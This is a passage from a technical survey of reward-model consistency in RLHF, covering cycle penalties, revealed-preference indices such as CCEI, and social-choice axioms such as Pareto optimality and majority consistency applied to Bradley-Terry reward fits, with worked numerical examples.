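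That leaves the fitting procedure as a possible explanation. They ran gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 that decayed over time, but they report neither the number of steps nor a check that the scores had converged. Stopping early would produce the reported minimum at an intermediate level of detail. The scores start out equal or nearly equal, so every embedding begins with about the same total loss. If the loss is an average over pairs, each group's score moves more slowly when there are more groups, because each group takes part in a smaller fraction of the pairs. After a fixed number of steps, a coarse embedding has reached its lowest loss, which is only a modest improvement, an intermediate one has reached a lower loss, and a very detailed one is still near its starting loss. Weighting all pairs of groups equally, regardless of how many items they contain, could also keep the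 fit from minimizing the measured loss. The appendix doesn't show which of these happened, and in the real datasets the groups may also not have been nested. Running the fit to convergence on the synthetic data, where the embeddings are nested by construction, would show whether the minimum remains.

For DPO, the appendix explains that Dong and colleagues computed implicit rewards from one fixed trained policy and averaged them within each group, without refitting anything as the embedding grew. A coarse embedding averages away errors in the policy that a detailed one exposes. If every pair were truly even and the policy's implicit rewards were random, the loss would rise with the size of the embedding even though the votes contained no cycle. The DPO curves therefore describe that policy and can't be used to determine which embedding would be best for training one.

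The theory for DPO also contains a slip. The original proof uses the fact that the embedding loss is at least twice the mean squared error in the win rates, but the DPO version replaces 2 with 8. If pairs with win rates of 60% and 40% average to 50%, the mean squared error is 0.01 and the embedding loss is 0.020, well below the 0.08 that the DPO version requires. The bound holds with the smaller constant.

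### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Developers often collect new comparisons on responses from the latest policy and then retrain the reward model. Dong and colleagues ask whether this would gradually move the embedding towards a good balance, and find no reason to expect that it would. In their model, each round makes a response more common in proportion to an exponential function of its reward. The embedding's error therefore grows if its mistakes are concentrated among highly rewarded responses, and shrinks if they are concentrated among the others. Cycles likewise become more frequent if they are concentrated among highly rewarded responses, and less frequent if they are not. In a ten-round synthetic run that started with an embedding unable to distinguish any responses, the total excess loss rose.

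The process can stop only when the reward gives the same score to every response that the policy still produces. This result depends partly on the assumption that each round of training multiplies the previous round's probabilities. The usual penalty instead ties the policy to a fixed starting point, which can offset the effect of unequal scores. Even with this penalty, the policy determines which responses annotators see, and when their votes are inconsistent, that affects the reward.

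### When less detail helps

A coarser embedding can be the better choice when the reward model must predict new votes. By a standard approximation, each extra score estimated from $N$ votes adds about $1/(2N)$ nats per comparison to the loss on fresh data. The 31 free scores in the Chatbot Arena test, fitted to 15,001 votes, would add about 0.0010 nats. Xing found an excess misfit of about 0.0009 nats in that test, after allowing for noise. Estimating the scores would therefore add about as much loss on those data as the contradictions did, and that loss would be present even if the votes were perfectly consistent.

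A coarser embedding can also prevent a ranking error that the loss does not reflect. In the table for Xing's three responses, the embedding that separates all three has the lowest loss, 0.0416 nats, but wrongly ranks B above A. The embedding that merges A and B treats them as equal and has a slightly higher loss, 0.0425 nats. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would pick the one with the wrong order, even with unlimited votes.

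## Adding constraints through the architecture, the loss or the training data

A coarse embedding is one of many restrictions that a developer can place on a reward model. A true restriction reduces the number of votes needed, because it leaves less for them to determine, but a false one adds an error that no number of votes will remove. The effect of a restriction also depends on where the developer adds it. An architecture can make violations impossible for every input, a penalty in the loss discourages them on the inputs that training covers, and the developer can leave them out of the training data.

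### Architecture

The scalar reward model is the standard hard constraint for language. It forces the cycle sum to zero for every triple of responses, including triples that nobody has compared. For ten responses to a prompt, it estimates 9 differences in reward, while a model that predicts every pair separately estimates 45 log-odds. Each extra quantity estimated from $N$ votes adds about $1/(2N)$ nats to the expected loss per comparison on new votes, so the constraint lowers that loss by about $18/N$ nats. If contradictions in the votes raise the scalar model's loss by 0.0009 nats per comparison, as in the Chatbot Arena votes after allowing for noise, the constraint improves predictions until those ten responses have about 20,000 votes. For three responses in a cycle where each beats the next two-thirds of the time, it stops helping after about nine votes.

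A pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts the log-odds $g(A,B)$ that the first one wins. Nothing then guarantees that it gives the same verdict when the responses swap places. Suppose $g(A,B)=0.8$ and $g(B,A)=0.2$. The model predicts that A wins 69% of the time when A comes first, and that B wins 55% of the time when B comes first. An antisymmetric head removes the conflict by using

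$$h(A,B)=\tfrac12\big[g(A,B)-g(B,A)\big]$$

which changes sign whenever the responses swap places. Here $h(A,B)=0.3$, so A wins 57% of the time in either order. The part that the formula discards, 0.5, is the model's bias towards whichever response comes first.

Averaging over both orders, as Xu and colleagues did with AI judges, imposes antisymmetry but cannot rule out intransitivity, because antisymmetry constrains each pair separately. The two-thirds cycle, for example, is antisymmetric. Developers who give up the scalar score, as in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), do so because a pairwise model can represent such cycles.

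Antisymmetry is one of the safest constraints, since the order of presentation has no bearing on which response is better. But it doesn't correct badly collected votes. If annotators always saw A first, their bias towards the first response looks like a preference for A, and an antisymmetric model will learn it.

Monotone networks guarantee that the reward never falls when a chosen attribute rises. One way to build them is to use activation functions that never decrease and allow only non-negative weights on every path from that attribute to the output, so that the slope of the reward with respect to the attribute is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. For language, the attributes would have to be scores such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The simplest monotone network is a weighted average with positive weights, which is already a common way to combine such scores, according to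 Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. A deeper network could let the value of extra helpfulness depend on how harmless the response is, while still rewarding both.

Requiring that the reward never fall as a feature increases is risky, because many features improve an answer only up to a point. Suppose answers with 0, 3 and 10 citations have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. A reward model that cannot lower its score as citations increase can at best score the last two equally. It then predicts a 50% split where 73% of annotators prefer the answer with 3 citations, and it never penalizes the policy for adding more.

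### Andrews's penalty and the CCEI

A penalty in the loss is a weaker constraint than one built into the architecture, because the data can outweigh it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties based on theorems that give the exact conditions under which some objective could explain a set of choices. Without human labels, the procedure generates synthetic choice problems, elicits a language model's answers, and computes a number that is zero when the answers are rationalisable and grows the further they are from being so. The penalty applies to the language model's own choices, not to a reward model, and Andrews reports no training experiment.

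In the version for preferences, the language model receives a role, a list of prices and a budget, and divides the budget among goods. GARP is only a pass-or-fail test of these purchases, so Andrews measures the degree of failure with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973.

Let $w_t=p_t\cdot x_t$ be the amount spent on basket $x_t$ at prices $p_t$. Under GARP, the choice of $x_t$ ranks it at least as high as any basket $x_s$ that cost no more. Now shrink every budget to a fraction $e$, so that the comparison counts only if

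$$p_t\cdot x_s\le e\,w_t$$

A smaller $e$ leaves fewer comparisons and so fewer chances of a contradiction. The CCEI is the supremum of the values of $e$ at which the choices still pass, and the penalty is $1-\text{CCEI}$.

In week 1, the earlier shopper bought 1 bread and 2 cheese at prices of 1 and 2. In week 2, the prices were reversed and the shopper bought 2 bread and 1 cheese. Each week the shopper spent 5, when the other basket cost 4. At $e=0.9$ the budgets shrink to 4.5, which still more than covers the other basket, so the contradiction remains. At $e=0.8$ they shrink to 4, exactly the cost of the other basket, so neither comparison is strict and GARP holds. The CCEI is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

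If the shopper had bought 1.5 bread and 1.75 cheese in week 1, also for 5, that basket would have cost 4.75 in week 2. The contradiction would disappear once $e$ fell to 0.95, so the penalty would be only 0.05. With 2 bread and 1.5 cheese, the penalty would be zero. The penalty therefore shrinks smoothly as the choices become more consistent, which makes it usable in training. But lowering $e$ breaks a loop of comparisons as soon as it removes one of them, and the index depends on the loop that needs the lowest $e$ to break. Even with fifty purchases, the penalty typically depends on a single ratio of costs, and reducing milder contradictions elsewhere doesn't lower it.

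The CCEI can also miss a violation. If the week 1 price of each good is 1 instead, the shopper's basket and the alternative both cost 3, so the choice implies that the shopper ranks the week 1 basket at least as high as the other. The week 2 choice still implies that the shopper ranks the other basket strictly higher, so GARP fails. Yet any $e$ below 1 removes the week 1 comparison, so the CCEI is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if prices come independently from continuous distributions, the language model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that problem. Another option is an index of how much money a trader could extract from the contradictions. That index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when a basket changes slightly.

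Andrews describes two more penalties of the same type. One applies to probabilities. If a language model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6, someone who stakes half a unit against each wins 0.1 whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.1. The other tests whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility can explain a series of bets. Suppose one claim pays out if it rains, another pays out if it doesn't, and a model buys 3 units of each when they cost the same. When the rain claim costs twice as much as the other, the model buys 4 units of the rain claim and 2 of the other. It has bought more of the claim that became relatively more expensive, which is inconsistent with any such beliefs and utility. Discounting the larger payoff in each comparison by 25% removes the contradiction, so the penalty is 0.25.

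These penalties don't favour any particular objective, so they cannot replace human feedback. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals. The penalties may also have little to correct in easy problems. GPT-3.5 already averaged a CCEI above 0.997 in two-good budget tasks that Andrews cites, and richer problems would be a harder test.

### A cycle penalty in a real training loss

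Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, put a penalty on cycle sums into an actual training loss, though also for a language model's own choices. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investment portfolios according to a chosen utility, which rises with the expected return and falls with risk. The main term of the loss pushes the model's log-odds for each pair of portfolios towards a multiple of the difference in utility. For three portfolios, a further term penalises

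$$\rho\big(g_{AB}+g_{BC}-g_{AC}\big)$$

where $g_{AB}$ is the log-odds of choosing A over B, and $\rho$ is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so that a few large cycles don't dominate. This term also penalises choices with the wrong sign. Another term imposes antisymmetry softly, by penalising the sum of the log-odds before and after the two portfolios swap labels.

The table compares the full loss with an earlier one that aimed mainly at the utility differences. Every index has a maximum of 1.

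| Target and loss | Treats identical portfolios equally | Transitive | Unaffected by adding a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More risk-averse, earlier loss | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| More risk-averse, full loss | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |
| Nearly risk-neutral, earlier loss | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| Nearly risk-neutral, full loss | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The full loss made the model much less sensitive to irrelevant options, but it did not improve transitivity. For the more risk-averse target, 5 of 120 triples now formed cycles. The cycle term may have been inactive. Buchanan and Foster say that terms without matching examples are left out of a run, and their list of training data includes no triples for this term. They did not test the term on its own. For the nearly risk-neutral target, they also changed the scale of the log-odds, the amount of data and the length of training.

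More fundamentally, the experiment shows little about cycle penalties because the main loss term already trains the model to predict differences in one utility, and these sum to zero around every loop. A model that fit these targets exactly would have no cycles, with or without the penalty. A penalty is useful only when the targets themselves are inconsistent, as human votes are.

### What a cycle penalty would do to a preference model

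The corresponding penalty for a pairwise preference model would average squared cycle sums over sampled triples of responses. The following version is an illustration, not a published method. If $f_{AB}$ is the predicted log-odds that A beats B, the loss would be

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{votes}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(f_{AB}+f_{BC}+f_{CA})^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{votes}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model should be antisymmetric, since otherwise order effects would enter the cycle sum. Applying the penalty to a scalar reward model would achieve nothing.

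For three responses with equal numbers of votes on each pair, we can work out the result. Reducing the cycle sum from its observed value $C_0$ to $C$ moves each of the three log-odds by a third of the reduction. By the one-eighth rule, this adds about $(C_0-C)^2/72$ to the loss on the votes. Balancing that against $\lambda C^2$ gives

$$C=\frac{C_0}{1+72\lambda}$$

Applied to the 60% table, the formula gives these predictions:

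| Penalty $\lambda$ | Cycle sum | A over B, and B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1/72 | 0.20 | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| 1/8 | 0.04 | 57.0% | 62.9% |
| No limit | 0 | 56.7% | 63.2% |

The model reproduces the votes when there is no penalty and approaches the scalar fit as the penalty grows without limit. Intermediate values make sense when cycles are partly real and partly noise. With 100 votes per pair, chance alone typically produces a cycle sum of about 0.35. Suppose real cycle sums are typically about 0.25, which in a triangle corresponds to the misfit in the Arena votes. The best prediction then keeps about a third of the observed cycle sum, since $0.25^2/(0.25^2+0.35^2)\approx 0.34$, and a $\lambda$ of about 1/36 achieves this.

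The same penalty would be a mistake for the three groups of annotators whose majorities form a cycle. At $\lambda=1/8$, the model would predict that each majority wins 52% of the time, when the actual rate is 67%, and collecting more votes without changing $\lambda$ would not bring the prediction closer to 67%.

### Consistency losses for language judges

Developers have tried other consistency terms when training language models that act as judges. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a language model to give both scores and pairwise verdicts. The reward for a pairwise verdict is 2 if it agrees with the reference scores of the two responses, and 0 otherwise. Verdicts that always agreed with such scores could not form cycles, so this reward encourages transitivity without a check on triples of responses, but it also passes on any errors in the reference scores. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains reward models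 that write out their judgments, with one reward for a consistent answer, another for a consistent critique, and a penalty of 5 for an invalid format. Rewarding consistency alone cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

*PreResQ-R1* (2025) rewards transitivity over triples, but for models that rate image quality. It compares predicted scores, and comparisons among three numbers cannot form a cycle. The triplet term therefore mainly adds weight to ordering all three images correctly.

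*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) constrains language reward models to give similar rewards to neighbouring partial responses, which are the same response cut off at slightly different points. The constraint is stronger when the language model was more likely to write the text that separates them. Directly minimising the difference between neighbouring rewards works poorly at the start of training, when the rewards are still random, so the method uses each partial response's reward to weight the training label of its neighbour. The assumption that likely text changes the reward little is plausible for most words, but it fails when a single word that the model considered likely ruins the answer, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, because the reward should then fall sharply.

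### Consistent training data

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses training data instead of a penalty to add its constraint. The model is Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose time-series forecaster, so the experiment involves neither language nor a reward model. The aim was to predict what people would buy at new prices.

Aguiar and Kashaev first simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods with a budget of 100. For each purchase, the program drew random budget shares until the resulting basket kept the shopper's history consistent with GARP. If it ran out of attempts, it kept the last draw, so a few histories may violate GARP. Because the method only checks for GARP, it doesn't require choosing a formula for the shoppers' utility. They then trained Chronos-2 further on 40,000 of these shoppers and used the rest for validation.

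They then tested it on 154 real people from a portfolio-choice experiment. The forecaster used each person's first 35 choices and the upcoming prices to predict up to 15 further choices. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual baskets.

| Choices predicted | Before training on simulated shoppers | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
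| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP over all 50 choices, and the average CCEI was 0.87. Data that satisfied GARP therefore improved predictions even though most of the people violated it. At a horizon of ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people but got worse for 33.

The experiment doesn't show that GARP caused the improvement, because it has no control trained on simulated shoppers who violate GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev's row for random purchases reports random predictions, not the predictions of a forecaster trained on random shoppers. Such a forecaster could plausibly do well. Without the GARP check, the simulated shoppers would still spend exactly 100 each time and give each good a third of the budget on average, so the average quantity of a good would halve whenever its price doubled. A forecaster that had never seen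 budgets could learn a lot from that alone. Training one on the same simulation with the check switched off would show how much GARP adds.

Aguiar and Kashaev raise three objections to Andrews's penalty: it may affect the optimiser in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its strength, and other researchers have found the CCEI highly sensitive to the design of the test. The first two apply to nearly any penalty, and training on simulated shoppers also involves choosing settings, such as how many to simulate and how long to train. The third is more specific to this penalty, because if the CCEI depends heavily on which prices the designer picks, so does the penalty's effect on the model. Aguiar and Kashaev still regard the two approaches as complementary, since the simulated shoppers shape the training data while the penalty corrects the model's behaviour.

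For language-model judges, one can instead remove inconsistent examples from existing data. *ELSPR* draws a graph with an arrow for each preference and treats a pair as tied if the verdict changes with the order in which the responses are shown. It then locates cycles by finding groups of responses that can all reach one another along the arrows, and filters out the preferences that cause the cycles.

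Filtering makes sense if the cycles are mistakes, but if they come from real disagreement, it hides that disagreement and leaves the reward model overconfident. If a developer deletes all the votes between A and C in the two-thirds cycle, the remaining votes fit a Bradley-Terry reward exactly. That reward predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, even though C won two-thirds of the deleted votes.

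### Limits on reward gaps

Other constraints limit the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. A scalar reward model can satisfy every consistency condition and still assign gaps that are far too large, because the loss on a pair with a single vote always falls as the gap widens. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, attribute the uncontrolled growth of reward scores during reinforcement learning to the lack of a limit on this gap. Their method controls the gap during reward model training using the ratio of the two responses' lengths and the cosine similarity between them. They report that it restrains the scores and improves the trained language model, and that it also works with DPO.

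When a reward model assigns each item a scalar reward, limiting the reward difference for some pairs also limits it for others. If the rewards for A and B can differ by at most 1, and those for B and C by at most 1, then those for A and C can differ by at most 2, regardless of how annotators compare A and C.

Similar texts can also differ in ways that matter a great deal. Two medical answers may be identical except for a misplaced decimal point. If 95% of annotators prefer the correct one, the reward difference should be about 3. Limiting the difference to 1 because the texts are similar would cut the predicted share to 73%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy would still strongly favour the correct answer, because its odds would rise by a factor of $e^{10}$ instead of $e^{30}$. But other errors in the reward could more easily outweigh the smaller difference. For example, an extra 1.5 for a friendlier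 tone would make the wrong answer score higher with the limit but not without it.

### Invariance to rewording

A reward model's judgments should not change when the same request is worded differently. Buchanan and Foster's check of language models' own choices shows that consistency within one wording doesn't guarantee this. They presented the same portfolio problems in three wordings and estimated each model's risk aversion from its choices.

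| Model | Risk aversion in the three wordings | Share of transitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091, 0.0002, 0.0058 | 99%, 100%, 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045, 0.0044, 0.0050 | 97%, 98%, 99% |

Llama's choices were almost perfectly transitive in every wording, but the utility they implied changed greatly from one wording to another, while Gemma's changed very little. The training loss in the same paper penalises sensitivity to labels and to irrelevant options, but not sensitivity to wording.

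Andrews suggests generating each formal problem first and then describing it in several ways, so that contradictions between descriptions count towards the penalty. A similar penalty for a reward model, again as an illustration, would be

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $x'$ is a rewording of the prompt $x$. It compares differences because Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Penalising the difference between $r(x,y)$ and $r(x',y)$ directly would force two such constants to match, which is harmless but does not by itself make the comparisons reliable unless it holds for every response.

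Rewording the response is riskier than rewording the prompt, because wording is part of what people judge. If 60% of annotators prefer the plainer of two versions with the same content, its reward should be 0.41 higher. A constraint that gives both versions the same reward removes this difference, so the policy is no longer rewarded for the plainer wording. Rewording a prompt can also change what a good answer is. For example, a request in a child's words calls for a different explanation from the same request in technical language.

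### Rewards with diminishing returns

Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply this idea to the rewards themselves. When developers add a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward, a very helpful answer can make up for being dangerous. To prevent this, they transform the harmlessness reward before adding it:

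$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & \text{if } r>0\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

The transformation gives gains above zero diminishing weight and doubles losses below zero. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 0.5 and 0. Adding the raw scores ranks the first answer higher, by 1 to 0.5. Doubling the loss alone lowers the first answer's total to −1, so the transformation ranks the second answer higher.

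The method is named after the Inada conditions, which also require the value of an extra unit to approach infinity as the amount falls to zero. This transformation has a constant slope of 2 below the threshold, so it follows the general shape but doesn't meet all the conditions.

The language-model experiments used Gemma 2B for the policy and for the two reward models, which were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the resulting policy's responses against those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. The win rates exclude ties.

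| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness: wins | Ties | Helpfulness: wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Only the curve above zero | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Only the doubled losses below zero | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The diminishing returns contributed little to this result. On their own, they made the policy evade questions, and its helpfulness collapsed. Doubling the losses alone did about as well as the full transformation. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate averaged 58% over the two measures, compared with 56.5% for the full version. The plain sum was also a weak baseline, since the policy trained on it filled its answers with disclaimers and stock phrases such as "I hope this helps!" The sum gave both rewards equal weight, and tuning the weight on harmlessness would have made the comparison fairer.

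A more basic problem is that the transformation needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry votes do not provide. Harmlessness rewards of 1 and 0 for two responses predict the same votes as rewards of 6 and 5. After the transformation, the first pair differs by 0.69 and the second by only 0.15, so the strength of the preference for the safer response depends on a constant that the votes do not determine. A developer could fix the zero by also asking annotators whether each response is acceptable on its own, and placing it at the reward where their answers change from no to yes.

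## Requiring social-choice axioms of the learned ranking

A reward model could satisfy every consistency condition described so far by copying one annotator and ignoring the rest. Its scores would form a perfect utility, with every cycle sum at zero, but would poorly summarize what the annotators wanted. When people disagree, a developer also needs constraints on how the reward combines their preferences. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions such as elections, offers axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable way of combining preferences should meet. If we treat annotators as voters and responses as candidates, we can check a reward model's ranking against these axioms.

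### Unanimity, majorities and clones

The five annotators' rankings from the Borda count discussion illustrate three axioms. Three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response must receive a higher reward. All five annotators prefer B to C, so B must score higher than C. A Bradley-Terry fit satisfies this axiom if each response can have its own reward and annotators see every pair equally often, because it then ranks responses by their Borda count. Anyone who ranks B above C also ranks B above everything they place below C, so B's Borda count must be higher.

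Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. If the majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists and the axiom requires nothing. In the example above, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first and so violates the axiom. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with colours and calls the outcome counterintuitive, because red wins although three of the five people like blue best.

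Robustness to clones requires that adding near-duplicate responses does not significantly change the learned reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit with a penalty on large rewards lacks this property. For example, suppose that a language model produces four nearly identical versions of A, and that annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each version of A beats each of the other three half the time and beats B and C 60% of the time, for a total of $1.5+1.2=2.7$. B beats each version of A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of $1.6+1.0=2.6$. A now ranks above B, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

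Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each response by its similarity to the others. If each version of A gets a quarter of the usual weight, B comes first again. The axiom requires only that the number of copies not decide whether A or B wins.

### Linear rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

In elections, almost any voting method satisfies Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that reward models can fail it because they compute rewards from features. In the paper's model, the reward for a response with feature vector $x$ is $r(x)=\theta\cdot x$, where the weights $\theta$ are the same for all responses. This describes a reward model in which only the final linear layer is trained and the embedding stays fixed. Each annotator also ranks all the responses by a linear reward, but with their own weights.

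"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that a linear reward can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency when it minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss or nearly any other convex loss. This can happen even when every annotator has compared every pair.

The counterexample uses two features and six responses: A, B, C and a slightly shifted copy of each. The table gives one numerical version. The features have weights of 1 and 3 for 60% of annotators, and weights of −1 and 0 for the other 40%.

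| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Every annotator prefers C′ to C, but the fitted reward ranks C above C′. The fitted reward also violates majority consistency, because it does not reproduce the ranking held by the 60% majority.

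Twelve of the fifteen pairs compare a version of one response with a version of another, such as A with B′. These all split 60 to 40, as in the earlier 60% table, and the best fit to that table spaces A, B and C evenly. A reward that depends only on the first feature produces this even spacing, since that feature is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The fitted weights are therefore about 0.22 and 0.09, and the second is too small to put C′ ahead of C. C and C′ are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss on that pair.

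The published proof assigns weights of 1 and 1 to the majority, who would then prefer C to C′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that the theorem still holds after the correction.

### The rule that Ge and colleagues propose

One possible repair is to use only the majority's preference in each pair and ignore the size of the majority. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency for linear rewards, but not Pareto optimality. The rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51% one, so it may violate the unanimous preference when the features make it impossible to satisfy every majority.

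Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses that most annotators rank below it. The rule allows only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The number of linear programs needed to compute the ranking grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule satisfies both axioms, always ranks a response first if most annotators do, and keeps the winner in first place if an annotator moves it up.

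For the six responses in the table, the rule returns the 60% group's ranking, which reverses the other 40%'s preference on every pair except C and C′.

The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority for each pair, which a developer could estimate from a sample of votes. But it assumes that annotators rank by linear rewards, which guarantees that at least one ranking meets the conditions. It also produces only a ranking, without reward differences. To get scores, a developer can look for weights that put each response at least 1 above the next, but these gaps do not reflect how many people preferred one response to the other. The policy depends exponentially on the gaps under the penalised objective, so the developer would need another way to set them.

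### More flexible rewards or more even data

A linear reward may be too rigid. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, test this idea for feedback based on written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each principle as a voter. Unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators but common among three principles. A violation of Pareto optimality would then mean giving a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

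Hollender and Kraiczy show that making a reward model more flexible does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. Neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one can violate Pareto optimality, at least with a suitable limit on their parameters. In the proof for polynomials of degree $d$, $d(d+1)+2$ responses are enough to produce a violation, or eight for degree 2. The proofs fix the model's size first and then construct a dataset on which it fails, so they rule out a guarantee for all datasets but don't show how often ordinary data would cause a violation. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks used in language models.

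Changing the data works better, at least for linear rewards. A comparison then matters only through the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The direction of that difference determines which voters prefer which response, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality holds if these differences cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, and at least two voters' reward vectors point in different directions. The guarantee covers every possible pair of responses, even pairs nobody has compared.

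For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. If $u$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(u)=-\frac{u}{2}+\ln\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{u}{2}\big)$$

The last term is the same whichever response the voter chose. Its average over all directions depends only on the length of $\theta$. The first term averages to a negative multiple of $\theta\cdot\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the voters' weight vectors after scaling each to length 1. The loss is therefore lowest when $\theta$ points in the direction of $\bar v$. If every voter prefers one response to another, $\bar v$ also scores that response higher.

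For the two groups in the table, $\bar v$ is about $(-0.21,\,0.57)$. Up to a common scale, the rewards are 0.36 for B, 0.15 for A, 0.05 for C′ and 0 for C. C′ now ranks above C, as everyone wants, but B ranks above A, though 60% of annotators prefer A. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail even with uniform data, and they doubt that it is always desirable. With two groups, it would require the reward to follow the larger group entirely, even if that group had only 51% of annotators, when a compromise might serve both groups better.

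The November 2026 text of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* claims only Pareto optimality and leaves reweighting schemes to future research. However, an earlier abstract said that uniform data would recover "the axiomatic guarantees" in general, and Dong and colleagues cite the work as showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both axioms.

Pareto optimality can fail even with uniform directions if the lengths vary, but a developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Uniform directions are much harder to achieve, because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions and responses sampled from one language model probably differ mainly along a small fraction of them. Reweighting can correct an imbalance between directions that the data contain, but it cannot add missing ones.

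### When ordinary training follows the majority

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating so many axioms, because developers usually collect only one judgment per pair. The paper assumes that exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses to a prompt, and that each response can have its own reward. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 100%, so a response's Borda count equals the number of responses it beats, which is its Copeland score. If the votes form a ranking, the fitted reward model recovers it, and if one response beats all the others, it ranks first.

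Under this assumption, however, the "majority" on each pair is a single person. If we draw one of the five annotators at random for each of the three pairs, the votes match the true majority ranking (A, B, C) only 36% of the time. They put B first 40% of the time and form a cycle the other 24%. The theorem guarantees only that the fit respects the votes collected, which may not reflect what most people prefer.

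The theorem also depends on the assumption that each response has its own reward. A real reward model pools similar comparisons across prompts. If 60% of those comparisons favour responses like A over responses like B, the model is again fitting fractional win rates, and its ranking can revert to the Borda count. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation for the success of RLHF.

Pareto optimality can fail in this setting because Xiao and colleagues allow a labeler's choices to form a cycle. If a single labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the fitted model gives all three the same reward, even though every vote between A and B favoured A.

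When several labelers judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with a single majority verdict before fitting. If each labeler has a complete ranking and the rewards are unrestricted, this satisfies both axioms. It is the same majority-based loss that fails Pareto optimality in Ge and colleagues' model, where the rewards must be linear. The different conclusions come from these assumptions:

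| Method | Rewards | Comparisons | Pareto optimality | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One per response | All pairs equally often | Holds | Can fail |
| Bradley-Terry | Linear | All pairs equally often | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bradley-Terry | Linear | Uniform directions, equal lengths | Holds | Can fail |
| Bradley-Terry | One per response | One vote per pair | Can fail | Holds for those votes |
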